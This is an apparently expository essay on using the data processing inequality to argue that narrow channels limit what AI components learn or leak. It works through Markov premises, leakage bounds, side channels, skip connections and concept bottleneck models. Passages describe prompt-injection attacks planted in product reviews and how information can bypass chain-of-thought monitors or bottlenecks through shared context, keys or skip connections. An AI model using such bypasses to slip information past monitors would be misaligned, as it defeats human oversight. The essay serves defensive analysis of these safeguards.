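# Data processing inequality arguments for the safety of bottlenecks, and the premises they need

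## The data processing inequality and the safety claim built on it

The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It states that processing a message cannot add information about the thing the message describes. For example, a radio receiver first turns an analogue signal into digits, and if it rounds too coarsely at that step, no later filter or decoder can recover the lost detail. TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities*, an online text on information theory, uses this example to show why the early stages of a receiver matter so much.

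Designers of AI systems have based a safety argument on the theorem, or on its general idea without naming it. They place one component of a system behind a narrow channel and argue that the component can learn only what the channel lets through. If the channel carries one bit, the component can get at most one bit, whether it is a spreadsheet formula or a very capable language model. The argument is attractive because it seems to need only an account of the channel, while most arguments for the safety of an AI component need some account of what goes on inside it, which is hard to get.

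The argument involves three variables. The source, X, is the information the designer wants to withhold or limit, such as an input, a question or a secret. The bottleneck message, B, is what crosses the narrow channel. The downstream output, Y, is what the component behind the channel produces. The claim is that Y carries no more information about X than B does. Proving this requires a measure of information. It also requires a condition on how Y is produced, without which the claim is false.

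### Measuring information

The entropy of a random variable is the average uncertainty in it, counted in bits. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its result is rarely surprising.

Now take a source X with eight equally likely values, the strings of three binary digits from 000 to 111, and let the message B be the first of the three digits, the top bit. In this three-bit example H(X) is 3 bits. Someone who reads B has narrowed X down to four values, so the entropy that remains, H(X|B), is 2 bits. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

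I(X;B) = H(X) − H(X|B) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about B by exactly as much as knowing B reduces uncertainty about X. It is never negative, is zero only when the two variables are independent, and need not be a whole number. Tulsiani's university lecture notes, *Information and Coding Theory* (2025), give the example of two bits that are never both 0, with the three remaining pairs equally likely. Each bit alone has an entropy of 0.918 bits and the pair has 1.585, so the mutual information is 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585, or about a quarter of a bit. This seems about right, because a 0 in one place forces a 1 in the other, but a 1 leaves the other bit equally likely to be 0 or 1.

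Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|B), is the average number of bits of information that Y provides about X to someone who already knows B. It can be larger than I(X;Y), even though prior knowledge might be expected to leave less to learn. Tulsiani gives an example with three bits. The first two are independent fair coin tosses, and the third is 1 exactly when they differ. Because the first two bits are independent, their mutual information is 0. But anyone who knows the third bit can work out either of the first two from the other, so their conditional mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum possible. An output Y can therefore be uninformative about X by itself and still reveal X completely to a reader who knows the right extra bit.

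The condition that the theorem needs is that X, B and Y form a Markov chain, X → B → Y. This means that Y is independent of X given B:

P(y | x, b) = P(y | b) for all x, b and y,

or, in the terms just introduced, I(X;Y|B) = 0. Nature or the designer draws B with knowledge of X, and the component then draws Y with knowledge of B and of nothing else that bears on X. The component may toss coins of its own, so long as those coins have no connection with X. In the three-bit example, a component that repeats the top bit satisfies the condition. So does one that flips the bit one time in ten, and so does one that ignores it. A component that also sees the last digit of X, and lets that digit affect its output, does not.

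Despite the arrows, the condition concerns independence, not causation, and it holds in both directions: if X → B → Y is a Markov chain, then so is Y → B → X. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem*, a post on how information travels over long distances in a causal system, gives a physical picture. Wentworth draws boundaries through such systems, called Markov blankets, where whatever crosses the boundary accounts for all dependence between the two sides. His example is a closed box, whose contents can interact with the outside only through the walls, or through the state of the box at the moments when someone closes or opens it. To call a channel a bottleneck in the sense of the theorem is to assert that it is a blanket of this kind. It is easy to inspect the walls of a box and forget what was already inside when it was closed.

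### The inequality and its proof

If X → B → Y is a Markov chain, then

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;B).

The proof rests on the chain rule for mutual information: what a pair of variables tells about X is what the first tells, plus what the second adds for someone who already has the first. Nothing fixes which member of the pair comes first, so one can expand I(X;B,Y), the information that B and Y jointly give about X, in two ways:

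I(X;B,Y) = I(X;B) + I(X;Y|B)

I(X;B,Y) = I(X;Y) + I(X;B|Y)

The Markov condition makes the last term of the first line zero. Setting the two lines equal then gives

I(X;B) = I(X;Y) + I(X;B|Y),

and since I(X;B|Y) cannot be negative, I(X;Y) cannot exceed I(X;B). *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) has a compact version of this two-way expansion. Tulsiani goes through entropies instead. Given B, the output Y adds nothing about X, so H(X|B) equals H(X|B,Y). Dropping B from what one knows can only leave more uncertainty, so H(X|B,Y) is at most H(X|Y). Subtracting both ends from H(X) gives the same result. Either way the premise enters at a single step, where I(X;Y|B) drops out, and without that step there is no theorem.

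The proof also shows that the two sides are equal exactly when I(X;B|Y) = 0, that is, when someone who has the output would learn nothing more about X from the message. Statisticians call such an output a sufficient statistic. Tulsiani's example is a coin with one of two possible biases, tossed n times. The number of heads leaves out the order of the tosses but keeps all the information the sequence contains about the bias. In the three-bit example, a component that repeats the top bit keeps the full 1 bit. If it flips the bit one time in ten, I(X;Y) falls to 0.53 bits, and seeing B itself would restore the missing 0.47 bits (the entropy of a one-in-ten event).

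Recent papers on language models mostly use the theorem to set a ceiling on performance. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) describes an architecture in which a frozen network condenses the prompt into a representation and a second module reasons over that representation repeatedly. By the inequality, no number of passes can restore information about the prompt that the frozen network dropped. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality along a chain that runs from the correct answer through the input and the model's internal representation to the output. It concludes that a model cannot recover a larger share of the answer's entropy than the input contains. These papers treat the ceiling as an unavoidable drawback, whereas a safety argument relies on the ceiling and needs it to be low.

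### From bits to guesses

How low it is depends on the message, and there are two ways to find out. One is to measure or calculate I(X;B) itself. The claim that Y carries no more about X than this amount is the measured bound. It is as tight as the theorem allows, but it requires knowledge of how X and B vary together, which a designer may not have. The other way is to count. For a message with finitely many possible values,

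I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;B) ≤ H(B) ≤ log₂|B|,

where |B| is the number of possible messages. The first step is the theorem. The second holds because I(X;B) equals H(B) − H(B|X), and the subtracted term is never negative. The third holds because a variable with a given number of values is most uncertain when all of them are equally likely. The claim that Y carries at most log₂|B| bits about X is the size bound. It needs no data and no assumption about the distribution of X. Anyone who can list the possible messages can compute it.

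Bits are an awkward unit for anyone worried about a secret, who would sooner know how likely an adversary is to guess it. In the three-bit example a blind guess at X succeeds 1 time in 8. A guesser who has seen the top bit faces four equally likely values and succeeds 1 time in 4. One bit has doubled the odds, and this is an instance of a general rule: a message of k bits multiplies the best guessing probability by at most 2ᵏ. The proof takes one line. The best guesser picks, for each message b, the value of x that is most probable together with it, so the overall chance of success is

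Σ_b max_x P(x,b) ≤ Σ_b max_x P(x) = 2ᵏ · max_x P(x).

The inequality holds because x and b together are never more probable than x alone, and the final equality holds because there are 2ᵏ messages to sum over. If the Markov condition holds, someone who sees only Y can do no better than someone who sees B, so the rule also applies to the downstream output.

Cryptographers rely on this rule. *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on deriving secret keys from fingerprints and other noisy data, states it in terms of min-entropy, the negative logarithm of the best guessing probability. Its lemma is that a message with at most 2ᵏ values lowers the average min-entropy of a secret by at most k bits. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) extends the guarantee from X as a whole to any property of X. This matters for safety because an adversary may want only one property,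 perhaps one that the designer never thought of. The paper shows that the message multiplies the chance of guessing any such property by at most 2ᵏ, even if the adversary chooses what to guess after seeing the message.

A one-bit message can at most double the chance of guessing a property, but that is enough to take the chance from one half to certainty if the property is yes-or-no with even odds. The message length k is the total number of bits that cross the channel over the life of the system, so ten one-bit replies make a ten-bit message, which can multiply the chance by up to 1,024.

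The measured bound protects against guessing much less than its tightness would suggest. Issa and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith in which X is a random string of 80 bits. One channel discloses the whole string whenever its last three bits are all zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise sends a fixed symbol. A second channel always sends the first 11 bits. The first channel has the lower mutual information, about 10.2 bits against 11, because mutual information averages over the full disclosures and the more frequent fixed symbol. Yet an adversary who sees its output recovers the entire string at least one time in eight, while an adversary who sees the second channel's output has one chance in 2⁶⁹. The size bound does reflect the risk in this example, since the first channel can send about 2⁷⁷ different messages, which gives a bound of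 77 bits.

Fano's inequality is a standard way to turn mutual information into a lower bound on the error rate, but the bound tends to be loose. In the three-bit example, it guarantees only that a guesser who has seen the top bit will be wrong at least 37 per cent of the time, while the true figure is 75 per cent. A designer worried about a guessable secret is therefore better off counting the possible messages than measuring an average such as mutual information, provided there are few enough messages to count.

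### Two uses of the claim

The first use of the claim is to limit the information a component can obtain. Privacy is the plainest case, and work on fair machine learning has a version of it in which the source is a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) describe a trusted regulator, who may see the attribute, converting each person's data into a representation that no longer contains it. The regulator then gives the representation to companies that want to train models. Any model they train will be "by construction unaware" of the attribute. The inequality justifies the words "by construction": if the representation carries zero bits about ethnicity, so does every prediction computed from it. Zero leakage is hard to achieve, and *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025)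 relaxes the requirement to a fixed budget of permitted leakage, again under a Markov chain from the sensitive attribute through the data to the representation.

This guarantee protects people only as far as the representation is free of sensitive information, and Cerrato and colleagues found reason to doubt that it often is. They prove that a deterministic network whose layers send distinct inputs to distinct representations preserves all the information about the sensitive attribute at every depth, even where a layer has fewer numbers than the input. This is possible because a real number with unlimited precision has infinitely many possible values, so even a layer of ten such numbers has no finite limit on the information it can hold. The result no longer applies if the network rounds the numbers to a few bits or adds noise. The team also trained automated model-search tools to recover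 sensitive attributes from supposedly fair representations, in about 110,000 runs over six datasets, and concluded that deterministic methods without rounding have serious trouble removing the information. These findings are consistent with the data processing inequality, which guarantees only that later processing adds no information about the attribute and so offers little protection when the representation already contains all of it.

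Designers of AI agents, which are language models that can call tools and take actions, use a restricted channel against a different threat, prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a product review, hoping the agent will follow them. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) divide the agent in two. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model chooses the actions. The quarantined model can send the privileged one only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the application's designer has vetted. They argue that an integer "cannot contain an injected command". In their shopping agent, each review arrives as a pair of integers, one of which scores the review's support for the product from 0 to 10. Across three case studies, the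 success rate of attacks fell to zero.

Jacob and colleagues argue from the type of the data, on the grounds that a number is not a sentence. The size bound strengthens this argument by limiting how much information an attacker can send. A score with eleven possible values carries at most 3.5 bits, which leaves an attacker very little room. An unrestricted 64-bit integer carries up to 64 bits, enough for eight characters of text, and a long list of them could spell out a paragraph. Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of lists to prevent what they call decoding attacks, so they evidently recognize that restricting the type is not enough.

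The second use is about reading information rather than withholding it. The argument is that if all of a system's reasoning has to pass through a channel people can read, then people can read the reasoning. The classic design is the concept bottleneck model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built networks that grade arthritis from knee x-rays in two stages. The first stage scores ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the second computes the grade from those scores. They write that the prediction "relies on the input x entirely through the bottleneck". A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can change that one score and see how the grade changes. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) disputes that the scores carry only the information their names describe.

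People make the same argument about the chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its answer, with the question as the source and the answer as the output. If the answer depends on the question only through this text, a person who has read the text has seen everything about the question that shaped the answer. An ordinary model can also use the question directly while it answers, which is why some training methods remove its access to the question at that stage.

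The two uses depend on different parts of the theorem. Limiting the information that reaches a component requires the inequality and a small number on its right-hand side. The size of the channel hardly matters when the goal is to read a system's reasoning. Koh and colleagues also built a bird-identification model whose bottleneck of 112 yes-or-no attributes has room for 112 bits, although naming one of the 200 species in the dataset takes fewer than 8. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has room for more than 16,000 bits. Many questions would each fit into that space several times, so a bound of that size rules out almost nothing.

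The reader of a chain of thought relies on the premise itself, I(X;Y|B) = 0, which *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) calls the data-processing equality. It requires that, given the text, the answer reveal nothing more about the question. This can hold even if the channel is very wide, but it fails if information also reaches the answer by a second path around the channel. Even a path of one or two bits may carry what the reader was looking for.

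## The premises of the claim and what each failure costs

The equation I(X;Y|B) = 0 is short, but a designer has to establish it from particular facts about a system, such as which files a component can open, where its random seed came from and how many messages it has received. Stated in those terms, the safety claim has five premises:

1. The bottleneck message B is the only thing the downstream component reads that depends on X.
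2. The encoder, which writes B, and the decoder, which reads it, share nothing else that helps to decode B.
3. The B that the designer measured or counted is the whole of what crosses the channel.
4. The channel operates a known number of times.
5. The mechanisms downstream of the channel stay the same when the part upstream of it changes.

Premises 1 and 2 make the system a Markov chain. Premises 3 and 4 ensure that the right-hand side of the inequality covers everything that crossed the bottleneck. Premise 5 matters when someone replaces part of the system.

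Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, is unusual in openly stating the condition for the chain. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that AI agents load, and Metere wants to limit what a manipulated language model can leak while using one. A filter between the model and the computer's functions reduces each tool call to a label, either a capability the skill has declared or a refusal. A skill with ten declared capabilities has eleven labels, so each call carries at most 3.5 bits. Metere notes that the argument depends on the filter using the call alone, with no "extra randomness or side input slipping in at the second arrow".

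### The bound when the chain is broken

The two-way expansion that proves the theorem also gives the cost of a broken chain. If no term has to be zero, it reads

I(X;Y) = I(X;B) + I(X;Y|B) − I(X;B|Y).

Bun (2019), in *Introduction to Information Complexity*, a set of lecture notes, proves this identity first and the data processing inequality straight after it. The subtracted term is never negative, so for any three variables whatever

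I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;B) + I(X;Y|B).

The output's information about X can therefore exceed the measured bound by at most I(X;Y|B). This is not much help, because a designer who knew I(X;Y|B) would already know how badly the Markov chain assumption had failed.

A more useful bound comes from looking at what the component reads. Let the side input S be everything it reads other than B, and suppose that it computes Y from B, S and coin tosses of its own that are independent of everything else. Then X → (B,S) → Y is a Markov chain, however S and X are related, because the pair (B,S) includes all that the component had to work with. Applying the theorem to the pair and splitting the result with the chain rule gives

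I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;B,S) = I(X;S) + I(X;B|S) ≤ I(X;S) + H(B).

The term I(X;S) is the information about X that the side input S reveals by itself. The term I(X;B|S) is the information about X that the message B adds for a reader who already has S, and it cannot exceed the entropy of the message. A designer who measures I(X;B) is instead measuring what a reader without S can learn about X from the message.

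The gap between the two readers has an exact size. Expanding I(X;B,S) in the other order gives

I(X;B|S) = I(X;B) + I(X;S|B) − I(X;S).

If S is independent of X, the last term is zero, and the measured figure is too low by I(X;S|B). *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the same correction for a sequence of language-model agents whose secrets are independent of one another. An agent's output can still reveal more about its secret to someone who knows the earlier agents' secrets, and the correction equals that increase. Anyone who tests the agents one at a time, without that knowledge, will miss the increase.

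### Which bound survives

If S contains information about X, both the measured bound and the size bound can fail. In the extreme case, the channel carries a blank message, so both bounds are zero, but the component still outputs information about X by repeating S.

If S is independent of X but helps to decode B, only the measured bound can fail. I(X;S) is then zero, which leaves the size bound, I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;B|S) ≤ log₂|B|. But the measured bound can be zero even when the message conveys as many bits as its size allows, as a scheme in *Coordination Through Shared Randomness* (Kurri, Prabhakaran and Sarwate, 2019) shows. A coordinator shares one random bit with each of two processors, then sends both processors a single bit that is 1 if their random bits differ. Each processor can then work out the other's bit. Let X be the second processor's bit. The coordinator's message is independent of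 X, so the measured bound is 0 bits, but the first processor learns X completely, which is consistent with the size bound of 1 bit.

The size bound also leaves something standing when S does tell about X. For a reader who already holds S, the chain from X through B to Y is intact, so

I(X;Y|S) ≤ I(X;B|S) ≤ log₂|B|.

This limits what the channel adds to what the component already had. Likewise, the factor of 2ᵏ in the guessing rule still applies, but to the chance that a guesser who already holds S guesses correctly.

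Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a limited claim of this sort in *SEAL*. They train tool-using agents with hints about past mistakes, which could give away the reference solution. The hints come from fixed templates, and the information in one round's hints is at most the logarithm of the number of possible template configurations, conditional on the tool outputs and documentation that the agent sees anyway. Hu and colleagues add that this "does not guarantee absence of leakage". They are right, because the bound does not cover what the tool outputs themselves reveal.

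The table applies these results to five common ways for information to get past a bottleneck.

| Failure | What the component reads besides B | Measured bound | Size bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connection | X itself, or something computed from it | Can fail | Can fail |
| Shared context | Text that the upstream component also reads | Can fail | Can fail if the text tells something about X; otherwise holds |
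| Shared weights | Parameters shaped by earlier training | Can fail | Can fail if the weights have stored X; otherwise holds |
| Shared randomness | A key or seed drawn independently of X | Can fail | Holds |
| Environment state | A file or setting that the upstream component can alter | Can fail | Can fail |

A model's weights may or may not carry information about the secret, depending on its training data. A model that saw the secret in training may be able to produce it without receiving any message, but one whose training ended before the secret existed cannot. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which limits how much a publisher can write into a language model by sending an update, relies on the starting weights being settled before the new facts exist. Whatever the updated weights contain about those facts therefore came in the update.

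The entries for the measured bound assume that the designer measured I(X;B) without holding S fixed. If S is independent of X, the designer can get a valid bound for a given system by measuring the message with that system's actual weights or seed, because this treats S as known to the reader. The designer must know what S is to do this. A seed in a configuration file is easy to hold fixed, but a convention that two models picked up in training may not be written down anywhere.

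### Reading the premise off a causal diagram

A designer can check the Markov condition without data by using a causal diagram, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For the condition to hold, B must block every path from X to Y, where a path may follow arrows in either direction.

*d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on a UCLA blog about causal analysis, explains when a path is blocked. Normally, knowing the value of a variable blocks any path that runs through it. The exception is a collider, a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head. A collider blocks the path until someone learns its value, or the value of something it affects. Learning the value opens the path because two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is known. For example, if a lamp fails to light and the bulb turns out to be good,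 the wiring is more likely to be at fault.

Three patterns account for most of the trouble at a bottleneck. Here L is a common cause that nobody wrote into the design, and K is a shared key:

X → S → Y

X ← L → S → Y

X → B ← K → Y

Knowing B doesn't block either of the top two paths, since neither passes through B. The bottom path does pass through B, but B is a collider there, so knowing B opens the path. The diagram looks safe at a glance because the key has no connection with X and every arrow out of X goes into the bottleneck.

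The diagram also shows which of the two bounds is at risk. After finding an open path into Y through a side input, the designer checks whether that input is connected to X without conditioning on B. In the top two patterns, S is connected to X, so both bounds can fail. The collider blocks the path between the key K and X, so only the measured bound can fail in that case.

For a language model that writes a chain of thought, the diagram usually has an arrow straight from the prompt to the answer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) models this case and finds that a monitor gains something from reading the text only if the text carries information about the answer beyond what the prompt gives. This requirement is much weaker than the Markov condition, because a text can be very informative about the answer even when the answer also depends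 on the prompt in ways the text leaves out.

The test is reliable only if the diagram is correct, especially about which arrows it omits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes the convention that a double-headed arrow stands for a hidden common cause, so omitting one means claiming that no such cause exists. A designer who draws only the components and the wires between them therefore claims, perhaps without noticing, that training data, caches and clocks introduce no hidden common causes. The diagram must also have no loops, so a system that runs for many steps needs separate nodes for each step.

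An open path lets information flow, and Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, bound how much can flow through a noisy network. They assign each node a coefficient η, the largest share of the information about any source that can survive that node. For a channel that flips a bit one time in ten, η is 0.64. The share of the information that reaches the output is at most the probability that some path from the source would remain if each node were deleted at random with probability 1 − η. This bound is 0.64², or 41 per cent, for two such channels in a row and 87 per cent for two side by side. Most links in software copy bits without error, so their η is 1 and the bound rules out nothing for them.

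Guarantees about guessing face a similar difficulty. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, study the largest factor by which an output can multiply the chance of guessing any property of X. This factor is easy to bound along a simple chain, but they describe more complex networks as a significant challenge. Their bound for networks requires that, in certain channels, the second-largest probability that any input gives each output, summed over all possible outputs, not exceed 1. The message in the three-bit example fails this condition. Each value of the top bit is certain for four different inputs, so both second-largest probabilities are 1 and their sum is 2. Designers would usually do better to close a second path than to try to estimate what flows along it.

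### Counting everything that crosses, every time

Even if a diagram shows a single path through B, the bound calculated from B is wrong if B is not the whole message. Suppose one language model passes 64 tokens to another, from a vocabulary of about 150,000 entries. *StateBridge* (2026) calculates that the tokens carry at most 1,101 bits, however much information the sender holds internally. This limit applies to the whole message only if the sender passes nothing besides the tokens. *StateBridge* proposes that models exchange their internal states directly, and a limit based on the number of tokens gives no protection in such a system.

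A smaller mistake is to count the information in a decision but not in the content it lets through. *ChannelGuard* (2026) describes a gate that inspects the text passing between agents and then passes, compresses or blocks it. With three outcomes, the decision carries at most 1.58 bits. The paper notes that this limit covers only the decision, and that the compressed text the gate forwards can carry more. Metere's limit of 3.5 bits per tool call needs the same caution. A call has arguments, such as a file path or a network address, as well as a capability label. If the arguments reach the computer's functions, the label is only part of the information the call transmits.

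The position of the data can be part of the message. *In-Cell Learning* studies updates in which the publisher sends 4 bits for each weight it changes. If the publisher changes all 1.409 billion available weights, the update carries at most 5.6 billion bits. If it chooses which weights to change after seeing the facts, that choice also carries information. For an update that changes one weight in a thousand, the paper's formula gives up to about 11.4 bits per changed weight for the choice of positions, nearly three times the 4 bits of content. Sending nothing can also carry information, so a one-bit channel that the sender may leave unused has three possible messages.

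The number of uses also matters. Metere considers sessions of up to eight calls, and eight calls with eleven labels each allow about 214 million different sequences, or 27.7 bits. Message sizes can be added up this way even when each message depends on the replies so far. Bun proves that the total information two parties learn about each other's inputs, beyond what their own inputs already told them, is at most the average number of bits they exchange.

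Measured amounts of information cannot be safely added in this way. Suppose the first message is a random bit, and the second is the top bit of X, flipped if the random bit was 1. Each message is independent of X, so measuring them separately gives 0 bits for each, but together they reveal the top bit. A designer who relies on measurement therefore has to measure the whole sequence of messages jointly, which becomes harder as the sequence grows. The protection guaranteed by noise also weakens with repeated use. By Polyanskiy and Wu's bound for repeated use, the channel that flips one bit in ten may let through up to 95 per cent of the information after three uses, and over 99 per cent after five.

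### When the mechanisms change

So far X has varied within a fixed system, but designers also compare systems. A team might replace the model upstream of a bottleneck, find that the messages look the same as before, and conclude that the outputs will too. This conclusion follows only if everything downstream still works the same way.

John Wentworth's post *Bits of Optimization Can Only Be Lost Over A Distance* proves a theorem that rests on this premise. It concerns an optimizer, meaning anything that steers the world towards particular outcomes, and how much it can affect things far away. Wentworth compares two probability distributions over the same variables, one with the optimizer at work and one for reference, and measures the difference between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

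D(P‖Q) = Σ P(m) log₂(P(m)/Q(m)).

Wentworth's example is a marble that is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone tips the box on its side and shakes it, so that the marble ends up in one of the four lowest slots. The divergence between the new distribution and the old is 2 bits, which he calls bits of optimization.

Let M₀ be the optimizer's output, and M₁, M₂ and so on be layers of variables at increasing distance from it. Wentworth assumes that only the optimizer differs between the two cases, so the mechanism P(Mᵢ₊₁|Mᵢ) is the same in both. The theorem is that the number of bits at layer i+1 is at most the number at layer i. The proof uses the two-way expansion again, but replaces I(X;Y|B) with a term that is zero because it compares the mechanism with itself.

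The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average divergence between the distribution of Y given a particular x and the overall distribution of Y. The data processing inequality bounds it by assuming a Markov chain, in which the mechanism from B to Y is the same for every x. If a team retrains the downstream component along with a new upstream model, the mechanism differs between the old and new systems, and messages that look the same can produce quite different outputs. The bound from the channel's size still holds if the new system is a chain, but the measured bound needs to be measured again because the new upstream model may send more information about X through the same channel.

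A commenter on Wentworth's post said that the theorem is a known result, an information-theoretic version of the second law of thermodynamics that appears in Cover and Thomas's standard textbook, and that it is missing an assumption. Some arrows in Wentworth's picture of the layers run from later layers to earlier ones. The commenter considered the extreme case M₀ → M₂ → M₁, in which the layer labelled 2 comes causally before the layer labelled 1. By Bayes' rule, P(M₂|M₁) then depends on how likely each value of M₂ was to begin with, which the optimizer changes. So the supposed mechanism changes even though nobody has intervened on it.

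The commenter gave no numerical example, but one is easy to construct. Let M₀ be a fair coin in the reference case and always 1 when the optimizer is at work. Let M₂ copy M₀, and let M₁ copy M₂ but flip the bit with probability 1/10. The divergence is 0.53 bits at M₁ and 1 bit at M₂, so the bits of optimization increase over the distance from layer 1 to layer 2.

Wentworth accepted the point about the textbook but doubted that the direction of the arrows mattered. He replied that a chain with all its arrows reversed describes the same independences, and that if each layer screens off the earlier layers from the later ones, it should be possible to rewrite the whole sequence as a chain that points forwards. He was unsure how this would work with arrows in mixed directions. His reply is correct for a single distribution, but the theorem compares two and requires the conditional probabilities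 to be equal in both. Reversing an arrow keeps the independences but changes those probabilities. Wentworth also suggested that the order would be harmless as long as nobody intervenes on a variable. But replacing the optimizer is an intervention as the Stanford Encyclopedia defines it, because it overrides what determines one variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone.

The objection therefore seems right. As a repair, the commenter proposes requiring every variable in a layer to come causally after all the variables in the previous layer. The layers must also screen each other off, as Wentworth intended, because an arrow that goes directly from M₀ to M₂ satisfies the ordering but still breaks the theorem. An AI agent acting in a loop can easily violate the ordering, since its output at one step helps determine the message it receives at the next.

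## Skip connections and layers that carry more than their labels

A skip connection copies the values of one layer of a neural network into a later layer, bypassing the layers in between. Engineers use these connections because they make deep networks easier to train. If the bottleneck is one of the bypassed layers, the copy is a side input that carries information about X around the bottleneck, and both the measured bound and the size bound can fail.

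Suppose that in the three-bit example a skip connection carries the parity of X, which is 0 if the string has an even number of 1s and 1 if it has an odd number. The parity gives one bit about X, and the top bit gives another to a reader who already has the parity:

I(X;B,S) = I(X;S) + I(X;B|S) = 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

If a component reads a top bit of 1 and a parity of 0, X must be 101 or 110. The component's best guess is then right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time using the channel alone. Inspecting the channel would not reveal the problem, because it still carries exactly one bit.

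The effect shows up clearly in the U-Net, a network that marks out regions in medical images. Its layers get smaller towards the middle and then larger again, and skip connections link the first half to the second. Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, trained a 23-layer U-Net to outline cell nuclei and estimated how much information each layer carried about the input. Early in training, this amount rose at the layers where skip connections rejoin the main path, which it can never do along a Markov chain. Guo (2026), in *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders*, predicts how wide a middle layer must be for a network to reconstruct its input images to a given accuracy. To test the predictions on a U-shaped network, Guo closed the skip connections, which made the middle layer a true bottleneck, and kept a U-Net with all its skip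 connections as a control.

A small layer is therefore not enough to make a bottleneck. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) requires that the layer be smaller than the input and that no path lead around it. People who compress audio are unlikely to forget the second requirement, because their encoder and decoder usually run on different machines. *HARP-Net* (2021) calls a U-Net unrealistic as an audio codec because every skip connection would use up a significant number of bits. Within a single network, a skip connection doesn't have to send any bits between machines, so nobody has to count what it carries.

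### Deliberate bypasses in concept models

Designers of concept bottleneck models often add a bypass on purpose, because their lists of concepts rarely contain everything that helps to predict the answer. A model confined to the list tends to be less accurate than an unrestricted one. Koh and colleagues had already noted a drawback of bypasses. If the image also reaches the answer through a side channel, nobody can change one concept in isolation and see how that affects the answer.

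Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe all such models with one formula. Let x be the input, c the concepts, z whatever the side channel carries, and y the answer. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(z|x) p(y|c,z),

where the sum runs over all values of c and z. The concepts are the bottleneck message B and z is the side input S. In some models z is a list of unlabelled numbers, and in others it selects a logic rule for the final stage to apply to the concepts. The factor p(z|x) is what breaks the chain, because it lets the input affect the answer without passing through c.

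Debot and Marra switch off the bypass without removing it by replacing p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that does not depend on the input, such as the average of p(z|x) over the training data. In this "bottleneck mode", the input can affect the answer only through the concepts, so the Markov condition holds by construction. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the model gives the same answer in bottleneck mode as it does with the bypass on.

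A score estimated from a test set has sampling error, and the confidence interval Debot and Marra give for it is too narrow. For a score of 60 per cent on 1,000 cases, they use Hoeffding's inequality to give a 95 per cent interval of 58 to 62 per cent. Under that inequality, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²) for n cases. Setting this bound to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = 0.043, so the interval should run from about 55.7 to 64.3 per cent. An interval of ±2 points would take about 4,600 cases.

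The score limits how badly the Markov condition can fail. Debot and Marra round each concept to 0 or 1, so someone who knows the concepts can work out the bottleneck-mode answer, which agrees with the model's actual answer in a share SIS of cases. For a yes-or-no answer it follows that

I(X;Y|B) ≤ h(1 − SIS),

where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. At a score of 90 per cent, the answer may still carry up to 0.47 bits about X that the concepts do not, almost half of what a yes-or-no answer can hold. At 99 per cent the limit is 0.08 bits.

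A low score, however, does not prove that extra information got through. Debot and Marra describe a model with two yes-or-no concepts, where the correct answer is yes when exactly one of them is true. A final stage that only adds up weighted inputs cannot compute this from the concepts alone, but it can if the side channel supplies two further values, "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". These values add no information about X beyond what the concepts carry, so the Markov condition and the size bound both hold. The score is still low because the final stage fails without the side channel. This model is no concern for someone who only wants to limit information, but it is for someone who wants to read its reasoning, because the weights that decide the answer belong to unlabelled numbers.

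### Training a model to ignore its bypass

Debot and Marra also train the model with a penalty proportional to the divergence between its predictions in ordinary mode and in bottleneck mode, alongside the usual rewards for correct answers and correct concepts. The designer chooses the weight of the penalty according to how much accuracy they are willing to give up.

The experiments covered several kinds of concept model and two datasets. CelebA contains 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and its concepts are attributes such as blond hair, which do not fully determine the answers the model must give, such as whether the person is young. In MNIST-Addition, the model adds two handwritten digits, and the concepts are the digits themselves, which determine the sum. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels on both datasets, even on MNIST-Addition when their final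 stages were flexible enough to do the addition and the side channel could add no information about the sum.

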